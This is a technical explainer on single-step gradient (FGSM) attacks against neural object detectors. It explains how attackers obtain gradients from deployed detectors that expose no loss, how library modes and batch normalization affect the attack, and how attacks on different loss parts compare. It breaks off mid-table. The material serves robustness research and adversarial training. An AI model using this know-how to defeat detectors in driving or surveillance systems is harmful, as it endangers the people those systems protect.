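# Single-step gradient attacks on object detectors and the surrogate losses they need

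## One-step gradient attacks and what an object detector outputs

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a score and a class label such as "person" or "stop sign". Driving systems use detectors to read traffic signs, and surveillance cameras use them to pick out intruders. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks. Like the simpler networks that give a whole image one label, they can produce wrong outputs when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example.

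The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is one of the least computationally demanding ways to make an adversarial example. An attacker with access to the network's weights picks a single number, normally the training loss, computes its gradient with respect to each pixel, and changes every pixel once by the same small amount, up or down. For an image classifier, this number is readily available. A deployed detector returns boxes and scores but no loss, so the attacker must recover the training loss or build a substitute from the outputs, and the result of the attack depends partly on that choice.

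### Deriving the step

Let x be the image (a long list of pixel values), y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J(θ, x, y) the loss, which is large when the output is wrong. Training adjusts the weights to lower J on fixed images. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation η to the image that raises J as much as possible without changing any pixel value by more than a budget ε.

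J is a complicated function of the image, so the derivation replaces it with its linear approximation around x:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i, the rate at which J rises as that value rises. Each product gᵢηᵢ involves one pixel value only, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. With ηᵢ confined between −ε and +ε, the product is largest at +ε when gᵢ is positive and at −ε when gᵢ is negative. For the whole image this gives

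x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

and a predicted rise in J of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

If three pixel values have gradients 0.2, −0.5 and 0.01, and the budget is 0.03 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the step changes them by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × 0.71, or about 0.021. Because the step uses only the sign of each gradient, the value with gradient 0.01 moves as far as the one with gradient −0.5, though it contributes a fiftieth as much to the rise.

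Such small changes can do harm because there are so many of them. If the gradients have average size m, the n changes together raise J by εmn. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical change would be nearer εm√n, which is about 1,100 times smaller for a 640 by 640 colour image with 1,228,800 values. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits with random noise of size ε added, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%.

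Their best-known demonstration uses GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled one photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues added the sign pattern at ε = 0.007. After GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers, this value corresponds to the smallest step an eight-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern on its own does not resemble a gibbon, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

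For logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, the linear approximation leads FGSM to the worst perturbation the budget allows. FGSM raised one such model's error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks also behave almost linearly, and that this explains their vulnerability. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise by tracing the straight line from a clean image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, packed more densely than along random directions. The gradient therefore gives the best direction at the clean image, but that direction may not be the best a distance ε away. A longer step does not always help. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports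 an FGSM error rate of roughly 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale.

### Targets, clipping and repeated steps

The formula above is untargeted: any wrong answer will do. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t lowers the loss for that label instead, which turns the plus into a minus:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

Kurakin and colleagues often took as t the label that the network rated least likely.

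Either step can push a pixel out of its valid range. If a value of 0.99 rises by 0.03 to 1.02, the attacker clips it back to 1. Normalization can also make the step the wrong size. Most networks receive normalized pixels, which have had a mean subtracted and then been divided by a standard deviation. This doesn't change the sign of the gradient, but it does change the scale of ε. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a PyTorch tutorial by Inkawhich (2018), the standard deviation is 0.3081, so a step of 0.1 on the normalized values would move the original pixels by only 0.031. The tutorial's code therefore undoes the normalization, takes the step, clips, and normalizes again. The attack cuts a digit classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to 90.6% at ε = 0.1, to 32.5% at 0.25 and to 16.5% at 0.3, all on the 0–1 scale. Some papers quote ε on the 0–255 scale instead, where 8 is equivalent to about 0.031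 on the 0–1 scale.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), repeats the sign step at a smaller size, computes a new gradient each time, and moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Single-step attacks are still used because they need only one backward pass, the computation that yields the gradient. This matters most in adversarial training, which has to attack the images again as the network changes. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that one round of FGSM training takes as much computation as two rounds of ordinary training. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.1 FGSM perturbations a second on a language model with four billion parameters, compared with 0.5 for ten-step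 PGD.

The derivation does not require J to be a training loss. Ciosek and colleagues write the step for any differentiable score, such as the logit of the wanted label (a logit is a score before the network maps it to the range from 0 to 1). But J must be a single number, and a detector outputs hundreds of thousands of numbers.

### From one image to a list of detections

YOLOv3 is a one-stage detector, which means that it predicts boxes and classes for the whole image in a single pass. *TOG*, a paper on gradient attacks by Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), describes the detector step by step. YOLOv3 divides the image into grids of several resolutions and produces several candidate detections for every grid cell. With grids of 13, 26 and 52 cells a side and three candidates per cell, a street photograph of one pedestrian and one bicycle yields 10,647 candidates for its two objects.

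Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box (centre and size), an objectness score between 0 and 1 for whether the box contains any object, and one score for each class. With 80 classes, that makes 85 numbers per candidate and about 905,000 for the image, which together form the raw output tensor. Some detectors have no objectness score and instead rank candidates by class score alone or add a "background" class, which turns the 20 categories of the PASCAL VOC benchmark into 21.

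Two filters then cut the candidates down. YOLOv3 multiplies the objectness by the highest class score and drops every candidate whose product falls below a threshold. The survivors still include many near-copies of the same box, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes the highest-scoring candidate, removes others that overlap it too much, usually within the same class, and repeats this with the next highest that remains. Here are four of the candidates with invented scores, a threshold of 0.25 and an overlap limit of 0.5:

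| Candidate | Objectness | Best class score | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the pedestrian | 0.90 | person, 0.95 | 0.86 | stays |
| Same box, 20 pixels to the right | 0.80 | person, 0.90 | 0.72 | NMS removes it |
| Box around the bicycle | 0.70 | bicycle, 0.80 | 0.56 | stays |
| Box around a bush | 0.30 | person, 0.50 | 0.15 | falls below the threshold |

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both pedestrian boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 high, they share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000. Their IoU of 0.67 is over the limit, so the detector discards the lower-scoring box. The user receives a list with two entries.

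Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. Transformer detectors, starting with DETR, output a fixed number of predictions. Their training pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, so near-copies are rare and they don't need NMS. Some convolutional detectors no longer need it either. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most still depend on NMS, but that YOLO26 trains two output heads side by side, one with many candidates per object and one with a single candidate, and can use the second alone after training. An attacker who opens such a model may find two sets of outputs to choose from.

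### Right and wrong detections

Benchmarks compare the final list with boxes that people drew. A detection usually counts as correct if its class matches that of a true object and the IoU of the two boxes is above 0.5. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule.

The standard summary of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator ranks all detections in the test set by score and goes down the ranking, computing the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far) at each point. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. If the test set contains two people and the detector reports three, with only the second-ranked detection wrong, precision is 1 up to a recall of one half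 and 2/3 at full recall, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all classes.

Yahn and colleagues use the term this way. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reserves "mAP" for a figure that also averages over several IoU thresholds. It is harder to score well on this figure because some of the thresholds require tighter boxes. An mAP of 50% in one paper may therefore mean something different from 50% in another, even without an attack.

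Someone who looks at the boxes drawn on an attacked image can see three kinds of failure:

- An object vanishes. In one of the examples that Chow and colleagues print, YOLOv3 returns no detections at all.
- A false object appears, often along with many others. Attackers have also used floods of false candidates to slow down NMS, so that a detector misses its deadline in live video.
- The detector finds the object but gets its label or its box wrong. Chow and colleagues turned a stop sign into an "umbrella", and other attacks shrink the boxes.

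The benchmark counts these errors differently. When the detector labels the stop sign an umbrella, the evaluator records both a missed stop sign and a false umbrella. It also records a miss and a false detection when a box has the right label but shifts enough that its IoU with the true box drops below 0.5.

### Two uses of the word "surrogate"

Papers on these attacks use "surrogate" for two things. A surrogate objective is a number that an attacker computes, for instance from the raw output tensor, because the training loss is missing. The gradient still comes from the detector under attack. A surrogate model is a second, similar detector on which an attacker who lacks the target's weights computes the perturbation, hoping that it also works on the target. Yahn and colleagues call attacks of this second kind "surrogate-based" and equate them with black-box attacks.

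An attack can use a surrogate objective without a surrogate model, or a surrogate model without a surrogate objective. Someone with the target's weights but no training code needs only a surrogate objective. Someone with another detector's complete training code can use that detector as a surrogate model and attack it through its real loss. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Yahn and colleagues describe a method, EBAD, that computes its perturbations on several surrogate models but also requires the target's own loss, and they classify it as an attack on the target. Outside the attack literature, "surrogate" often refers to an objective. When Jocher and colleagues mention an "IoU surrogate" for rotated boxes, they mean a formula that replaces the true overlap.

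## Why a detector in use gives no loss to differentiate

During training, a program computes a detector's loss by comparing the network's outputs with annotations, the boxes and class labels that people added to the training images. Images in everyday use have no annotations, so the deployed code does not compute a loss and returns only boxes and scores. An attacker who has the weights can still compute gradients through the network, but must first choose which number to differentiate.

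### Two modes of one network

TorchVision, the PyTorch project's library of vision models, includes a Faster R-CNN whose behaviour depends on a training flag. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn*, the model requires both images and annotations when the flag is on. Its first stage compares the annotated boxes with anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes and shapes spread across the image. By default, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with an annotated box is at least 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. The code samples 256 anchors per image and computes an objectness loss and a box loss from them. The second stage treats the proposed regions similarly, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a sample of 512, and produces a classification loss and another box loss. The model returns the four losses, and the training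 program adds them.

With the training flag off, the same model takes only images. It drops candidates with class scores of 0.05 or less, applies NMS with an overlap limit of 0.5 and returns at most 100 detections per image. In Debian's copy of TorchVision's generalized_rcnn.py, the last step returns the losses if the flag is on and the detections if it is off. Calling the model in training mode without annotations raises an error.

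This is also a problem outside of attacks. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Get losses during validation torchvision FasterRCNN model*, a user wants the loss of a trained model on new data. The model returns only detections in evaluation mode and only losses in training mode. The training-mode loss also differs from run to run on the same image, probably because the model samples anchors and regions at random. This randomness affects an attacker who uses the loss, because pixel gradients close to zero can change sign between runs. Fixing the random seed makes the attack repeatable, and averaging the gradient over several runs makes the attack depend less on one sample.

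### One weight for every output

Let F(x) be the list of the detector's m outputs for an image x with n pixel values. The Jacobian J is the table of their derivatives. Its entry in row k and column i, ∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which output k changes as pixel value i increases. For a recent YOLO model with 80 classes and a 640 by 640 image, m is 705,600 and n is 1,228,800, so J has about 870 billion entries.

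A backward pass doesn't build this table. It starts from a list v of m weights, one for each output, and computes the product Jᵀv directly. The entry of Jᵀv for pixel value i is

v₁ · ∂F₁/∂xᵢ + v₂ · ∂F₂/∂xᵢ + … + vₘ · ∂Fₘ/∂xᵢ

If an attacker defines a single number S from the outputs, the chain rule gives

∇ₓS = Jᵀv, with v = ∂S/∂F

The objective therefore affects the gradient only through v, which sets how much each output counts. If S is the sum of all "person" scores, v is 1 for those scores and 0 for every other output. If S is the highest score in the image, v is 1 for that output and 0 for the remaining 705,599. The training loss also determines a v, and its values depend on the annotations and on which candidates the code matched to them.

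A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a detector has two outputs, a person score and a bicycle score, and the image has three pixel values:

| Output | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person score | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bicycle score | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

An attacker who wants both objects to vanish might minimize the sum of the two scores. Then v = (1, 1), the gradient is (0.1, −0.3, 0.4), and the FGSM step changes the pixels by −ε, +ε and −ε. With ε = 0.01, the person score falls by 0.007 and the bicycle score by 0.001 under the linear approximation. If the attacker instead counts the bicycle twice, with the same detector, image and budget, then v = (1, 2) and the gradient becomes (−0.2, −0.4, 0.7). The first pixel now changes by +ε, and under the same approximation the bicycle score falls by 0.007 but the person score rises by 0.001.

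FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so multiplying all the weights on the loss terms by the same positive number doesn't change the attack, and only their proportions matter. A classification attack with the usual loss keeps the proportions used in training, but an attacker who builds a surrogate loss for a detector has to choose them.

### Where the gradient passes and where it stops

An attacker can define S at any point between the network's last layer and the final list of detections. The later that point is, the fewer outputs still have a gradient. Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLO26, has published code that shows the stages.

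For a 640 by 640 image, the network's raw output covers three grids with 80, 40 and 20 cells per side. Each cell has one candidate, which makes 8,400 in total. Each candidate consists of 80 class logits and 64 numbers that describe the box, with no objectness score. All these numbers are differentiable functions of the image.

Decoding turns the 64 box numbers into four distances, from a point in the cell to the sides of the box. For each side, it uses 16 of the numbers to compute a weighted average of 16 possible distances, then scales the result to pixels. It also applies a sigmoid to each class logit, which leaves 84 numbers per candidate. Gradients pass through all of these operations, but their size changes. The sigmoid multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the score. This factor is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 but about 0.01 for a score of 0.99.

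**Threshold.** The code compares each score with a fixed value. The result is either true or false, and a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes it, so its derivative is zero. Detectron2, Meta's detection library, uses these results to select rows from the score and box tables, and the values in the selected rows keep their gradients. Later values don't depend on a candidate below the threshold, so they give it zero gradient, even if its score is only just too low.

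**Top-k selection.** Many detectors keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring candidates, before or after NMS. YOLO26's NMS-free head keeps 300. The selected scores and boxes retain their gradients, and the discarded ones receive none. Each detection's class label has no gradient because it is an integer, the position of a score in the table.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) returns the indices of the boxes to keep. It computes overlaps from the box coordinates but uses them only in comparisons, so the gradient does not reflect that moving a box by a few pixels can make NMS discard it.

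In the street photograph described earlier, the detector had two candidates for the pedestrian, with scores of 0.86 and 0.72, and NMS removed the second. An attacker who minimizes the scores in the final list gets a gradient only for the first candidate. If the step lowers the first candidate's score to 0.60 and leaves the second at 0.72, NMS will keep the second and the pedestrian will remain in the list.

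The boxes and scores in the detector's final list can still have gradients if the program has recorded the computation. Programs often don't record it, because recording takes memory and ordinary users don't need it. Some interfaces also convert the results to plain arrays, which breaks the link to the image. If an attacker wants the detector to report false objects on an empty road, the list may also contain no detections to start from, although the raw tensor still has 8,400 candidates whose scores the attack could raise.

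Another forum thread, *YoloV8 Gradients of prediction scores w.r.t input imgs are NaN*, records two failures of this kind. One user called the backward pass on a predicted class index and received an error because that tensor had no link to the computation. The other user could run the backward pass, but every entry of the gradient was "not a number". The cause was mixed precision, which speeds up training by using fewer bits for some calculations, and turning it off solved the problem. Neither failure is evidence of how well the detector would withstand an attack.

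### What the libraries return

The libraries place the boundary between network and post-processing at different points. This table lists what the model itself returns when a program calls it directly:

| Model | Training mode | Inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| TorchVision's Faster R-CNN | Four losses | Filtered boxes, labels and scores |
| Ultralytics YOLO, head with many candidates per object | Raw tensor | Decoded tensor and raw tensor |
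| Ultralytics YOLO, NMS-free head | Raw tensors of both heads | Up to 300 detections and raw tensors of both heads |
| DETR-type models | Class logits and boxes | Class logits and boxes |

In the YOLO and DETR rows, a separate function compares the outputs with annotations and computes the loss. This is more convenient for an attacker than TorchVision's arrangement, because the outputs the loss function needs are also available in inference mode. The first user in the forum thread had copied a line from the YOLOv8 loss function that accepts the outputs of either mode.

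YOLO26 has two heads. According to an Ultralytics guide, prediction uses the head that produces many candidates, followed by NMS, unless the user sets nms=False to select the NMS-free head. The default is slightly more accurate, with an mAP of 40.9 compared with 40.1 for the smallest model, but the NMS-free head is faster. Both heads receive the same image features from the earlier layers. However, in the head code that Ultralytics published before this option existed, the NMS-free head works on a detached copy of those features, which has the same values but lets no gradient flow back through it.

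Because of the detachment, the NMS-free head's errors don't alter the shared layers during training, and an objective built from this head's outputs has no gradient with respect to the image. If an attack program replaces the missing gradient with zeros, its sign is also zero, so the image stays the same and the detector appears perfectly robust. An attacker can avoid this by deleting the detachment, which leaves the outputs unchanged, or by computing the gradient through the first head and relying on the shared features to carry the effect over to the second. Using the first head isn't always possible because, according to Ultralytics, fusion, a step that prepares the model for faster inference, removes the unused head. The original training checkpoint still has both.

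In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks, *art.estimators.object_detection* provides a wrapper around a detector with two main functions. The predict function takes images and returns boxes, labels and scores as plain arrays. The loss_gradient function takes images with target boxes and labels, and returns the gradient that FGSM needs. The attack_losses setting selects which parts of the loss to include, by default the four that TorchVision's Faster R-CNN returns. For a DETR model, an example in *heart_library.estimators.object_detection package*, from the HEART library that extends the toolbox, names one classification loss and two box losses instead. Leaving out a part sets its contribution to v to zero, so two people who run "FGSM" from the same toolbox on the same detector may follow different gradients.

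ARES, an attack library from the THU-ML machine learning group at Tsinghua University, likewise calls for both a loss function and a predict function when a user adds a new detector.

### Recovering the loss or replacing it

An attacker with annotations can compute the training loss directly. Researchers usually have annotations because their test images come from benchmarks that include labeled boxes. In this case, v is the same loss used to train the detector, so the attacker doesn't need to devise a new formula. However, the attacker needs the loss code as well as the weights, and a company that distributes a detector may release only the weights.

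An attacker without annotations can use pseudo-labels. The attacker runs the detector on the clean image in inference mode, passes the same image and the resulting detections to the loss function as if the detections were annotations, and takes the gradient. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Adversarial for Object Detection Models* uses a related design, in which each attack starts from the original image and the detector's original prediction.

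The attacker has to decide which detections to use as pseudo-labels. TorchVision returns every detection with a score above 0.05, and at that threshold a bush with a "person" score of 0.15 is labeled as a person. If the detector finds the bicycle in the clean image but misses the pedestrian, the pseudo-labels contain only the bicycle, and the loss function treats the pedestrian's candidates as background. Raising the loss then pushes their "person" scores up and may cause the detector to find the pedestrian, which improves its result when measured against human annotations. Pseudo-labels can also lead to very small gradients, because the detector's predictions already match them.

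Published results don't always include which labels the attacker used. In *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*, Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) ran FGSM on a DETR model through the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and reported a 99% success rate on 100 driving images. Their general formula for an untargeted attack uses the model's own prediction as the label, but they don't state whether the labels in the detector experiment came from the model or the dataset. If they came from the model, the attack moved the detector away from its original output; if they came from the dataset, it moved the detector away from the annotated objects, which match that output only where the detector was already correct.

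The attacker can also build S from the outputs, for instance by adding up selected class scores. This requires no annotations or loss code, and it lets the attacker target a particular failure, such as an undetected pedestrian. However, the attacker needs access to the right outputs. By default, Ultralytics exports detectors that return the scores of all 8,400 candidates for every class. With nms=False, the exported file returns 300 rows, each with a box, one confidence value and a class number. An attacker who has only the second file can't use the scores of the other 8,100 candidates, even with software that computes gradients through the file.

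### What training mode does to the network

When an attacker turns on training mode to reach the loss, other parts of the network change too. The most important are the batch normalization layers, which keep the values inside a network in a convenient range. For each channel (one of the many filtered versions of the image that a layer produces), such a layer converts every value a into

b = γ · (a − μ)/σ + β

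where γ and β are learned constants, and μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation. In inference mode, μ and σ are fixed estimates that the network collected during training. In training mode, the layer computes them from the current input. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that it does so even when the input is a single image.

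For example, a channel might have the values 1, 2 and 3, with γ = 1 and β = 0. With a stored mean of 0 and a stored standard deviation of 2, inference mode gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Training mode uses the mean of these values, 2, and their standard deviation, about 0.82, to give −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a perturbation raises all three values by 0.1, the inference results rise by 0.05 each, but the training results don't change because the mean also rises by 0.1. The training-mode gradient is therefore zero along this perturbation, although the perturbation would change the deployed detector's output.

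An attacker who computes the FGSM step in training mode and tests the image in inference mode is testing it on a different function from the one used to compute the step. The attack may still succeed, since the two functions share all their learned weights. If it fails, the cause may be this mismatch rather than any robustness of the detector.

Training mode can also alter the detector permanently. Each forward pass updates the layer's stored estimates. At the default setting, each new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current input's value, so after ten passes only about 35% of the original estimate remains. Anyone who then measures the same copy's accuracy, even on clean images, is testing a different detector from the one the attack started with.

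The effect depends on the architecture. Valadi and colleagues report that YOLOv8 trains with active batch normalization, while developers usually fine-tune RetinaNet and DETR with the estimates frozen. In their study, which disabled dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), DETR behaved identically in both modes. They studied a different kind of attack, which tries to reconstruct a training image from the gradients with respect to the network's weights. On the smallest YOLOv8 model, it recovered a faint image in inference mode and nothing in training mode. The experiment shows that the mode can matter a great deal for a detector's gradients, but it doesn't measure how much FGSM would lose, because FGSM uses gradients with respect to pixels.

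TorchVision freezes batch normalization when it loads the first version of its pretrained Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, but uses ordinary batch normalization in the second version. In training mode, the same attack script can therefore work on the deployed normalization in the first version and on a different normalization in the second. Even the first version differs between modes, passing up to 2,000 proposed regions to its second stage in training mode and up to 1,000 in inference mode.

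An attacker can usually get the loss without these side effects. PyTorch keeps a separate training flag for every layer, so a program can switch the model to training mode and then switch the batch normalization and dropout layers back. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has separate functions for setting each of these two layer types. With Ultralytics models, the attacker can leave the whole network in inference mode and pass its raw output tensor to the loss function. For TorchVision, a user in the forum thread *How to compute validation loss for faster rcnn?* wrote a function that calls the library's internal steps one by one and returns both losses and detections. The user's evaluation loop runs it with gradient recording turned off, which is enough for monitoring a model, but an attacker would have to turn recording back on for the loss to have a gradient.

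## One-step attacks on the training loss and its parts

An attacker with annotations and the loss code can compute the gradient of a detector's whole training loss or of one part, such as the classification loss or the localization loss. The resulting attack steps can differ. Most experiments comparing these choices date from 2019 to 2022 and use older detectors, mainly SSD and YOLOv4.

### The parts of the loss

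SSD, the single-shot multibox detector, is a one-stage detector with no objectness score. During training, an anchor counts as matched if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.5, and as background otherwise. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, write the loss of such a detector as the sum of a classification loss and a localization loss:

L = L_cls + L_loc

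*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) defines both parts of the SSD training loss. The classification loss sums −log p over the anchors it covers, where p is the score for the annotated class if the anchor is matched and for "background" if it isn't. The localization loss covers only the matched anchors and sums a penalty on each error in the predicted box coordinates, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

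YOLOv4 has an objectness score as well, so its loss has three parts. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, write it as

L = L_obj + L_loc + L_cls

The objectness loss covers every candidate. If oₖ is the objectness of candidate k, the loss adds −log oₖ when the candidate is matched to an object and −λ log(1 − oₖ) when it isn't, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the background candidates count. The localization loss is 1 − IoU plus penalties for the distance between the two boxes' centres and for a difference in their proportions. The classification loss covers only matched candidates.

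"Classification loss" therefore means something different in the two detectors. In SSD, it includes the decision between object and background. In YOLOv4, that decision falls under objectness, and the classification loss only concerns which class a matched object belongs to.

YOLOv8 has no objectness score. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (Al Islam and El-Wakeel, 2026) gives YOLOv8's loss as a weighted sum of a box loss of the same kind as YOLOv4's, a classification loss, and a distribution focal loss. For each side of a box, the detector takes a weighted average of 16 possible distances, and the distribution focal loss trains those weights.

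An attacker can put the whole loss L into the FGSM formula or only one part. The step on the classification loss, for example, is

x′_cls = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL_cls)

and the steps on localization and objectness use L_loc and L_obj in the same way. Each step requires its own backward pass. The gradient of the whole loss is the sum of the gradients of its parts, but the sign of a sum isn't determined by the signs of its terms. Take an image with three pixel values and these invented gradients:

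| Loss | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Localization | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The two task gradients agree on the first pixel and conflict on the other two. Under the linear approximation, the three possible steps have these effects:

| Step | Signs | Change in classification loss | Change in localization loss | Change in total loss |
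|---|---|---|---|---|
| On classification | +, −, + | +1.0ε | −0.2ε | +0.8ε |
| On localization | +, +, − | 0 | +0.8ε | +0.8ε |
| On the total | +, −, − | +0.8ε | +0.4ε | +1.2ε |

The classification step slightly improves the boxes. The step on the total loss raises both losses, but raises the localization loss only half as much as the localization step does.

### Damage to the other task

In real detectors, an attack on either classification or localization usually harms the other too. Zhang and Wang tested this on a standard SSD with a single step and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. For candidates whose anchors had an IoU above 0.5 with an annotated object, they measured how often the predicted class was correct and the average IoU between the predicted and annotated boxes. The step on the classification loss lowered both figures, and so did the step on the localization loss.

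Zhang and Wang offer two explanations for why an attack on one loss can disable a whole detector. The separate final layers for classification and localization receive the same features from a shared base network, so a perturbation that disturbs those features affects both outputs. NMS also links the two tasks because it uses class scores to decide which boxes to keep. Zhang and Wang measured the outputs before NMS in the one-step test, so the cross-task damage there must come from the shared features.

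The test only covers candidates near annotated objects, so it can't detect false objects in the background. False objects do appear in Zhang and Wang's example images, which they made with 20 steps on the classification loss. At ε = 2, the detector misses a horse and a person, mislabels a dining table, and detects a chair where there is none.

This spillover also helps explain why different published attacks work. Zhang and Wang sorted eight of them by the losses they use. ShapeShifter, a physical attack on Faster R-CNN, uses only a classification loss. RAP, which attacks the region-proposal stage of two-stage detectors, and DPatch, which places a visible patch in the image, both combine classification and localization losses.

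### Misaligned gradients

Classification and localization share features, but their gradients don't match. Zhang and Wang plotted the classification gradient of each pixel value against its localization gradient, and the points didn't fall along the diagonal that matching gradients would produce. The gradients also covered different ranges of values, so one task can outweigh the other when an attacker adds the two gradients.

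They then generated many adversarial images from one clean image, each time starting from a different random point within the budget and increasing either the classification or the localization loss. They mapped the results onto a plane with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together. The groups produced by the two losses overlapped, but each also had a large region of its own.

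Choi and Tian made the same kind of map for YOLOv4 with an image from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. Their classification and localization groups didn't overlap, but the objectness group overlapped with both. They concluded that an attack on objectness has a better chance of harming all three tasks.

The difference could come from the detector, the loss formulas or the images. Each map shows adversarial versions of only one image, and t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Choi and Tian note that more samples might reveal attacks that affect both classification and localization. A gap on the map doesn't mean that the gradients oppose each other. Measuring how often the gradients' signs agree across many images would test this more directly.

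### Training on the stronger of two images

Zhang and Wang's main aim was to make detectors more robust by training them on adversarial images. They suspected that mixing conflicting gradients would produce poor training images, so their algorithm attacks each task separately. For each training image, it does the following:

1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the image.
2. From there, take a step of size ε on the classification loss, then clip the result so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range.
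3. Take a step on the localization loss from the same starting point and clip it in the same way.
4. Compute the total loss for both results and keep the image with the higher one.
5. Update the network's weights using that image.

The random start leaves many pixels short of the limit. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts 5 below its original value and moves up by 8 ends only 3 above it. A pixel that starts 5 above and moves up by 8 would end 13 above, so the algorithm clips it to 8 above.

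They trained SSD models in several ways and tested them on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. The figures are mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with ε = 8:

| Training | Clean images | Attack on classification loss | Attack on localization loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Attacks on the combined loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Attacks on classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
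| Attacks on localization only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Selection of the stronger image | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Selection did better than the combined loss by 9.3 points on clean images and by 10.8 and 4.7 points under attack. Its advantage over training on a single task was less consistent. The model trained only on classification attacks did about as well as selection against localization attacks, and the one trained only on localization attacks had a higher clean mAP than selection. All of these models scored at least 20 points lower on clean images than a model with standard training.

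The paper doesn't state how many steps the attacks in this comparison took, but the collapse of the standard model suggests that there were many. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, attacked a standard SSD on the same test set with the same budget. Its mAP was 16.2 after one step on the classification loss and 25.0 after one step on the localization loss, compared with 1.2 and 4.3 after ten steps. Zhang and Wang's results of 1.5 and 0.0 are much closer to the ten-step figures, and several of their other experiments used 20 steps. Their comparison therefore probably doesn't show what a single step does to a standard SSD.

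The number of steps can change which detector looks more robust. Chen and colleagues also tested SSD with a ResNet-50 base network. The standard model scored higher than an adversarially trained one under a one-step localization attack (42.0 versus 40.1), but lower under a ten-step classification attack (7.0 versus 24.4).

Later papers disagree about how many attack steps Zhang and Wang used in training. Zhang and Wang's published algorithm takes one step per task, and they describe it as a variant of FGSM. Chen and colleagues treated the number as unstated and based their estimate of training computation on ten, while Dong and colleagues attribute a 20-step attack to Zhang and Wang. The number affects comparisons of training computation. Chen and colleagues count 23 passes through the network per update for the ten-step version: ten for each of the two tasks, two to choose between the images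 and one to update the weights. By the same count, the one-step version needs five.

### The objectness loss in YOLOv4

Zhang and Wang's analysis has no place for objectness, because SSD doesn't have it. Choi and Tian compared attacks on all three parts of YOLOv4's loss and on their sum. They used KITTI, with three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian), and a subset of the COCO dataset with eight classes related to traffic. The clean mAP was 80.10 on KITTI and 66.10 on the COCO subset. A single FGSM step lowered it by this many points:

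| Dataset | ε (0–255 scale) | Localization | Classification | Total loss | Objectness |
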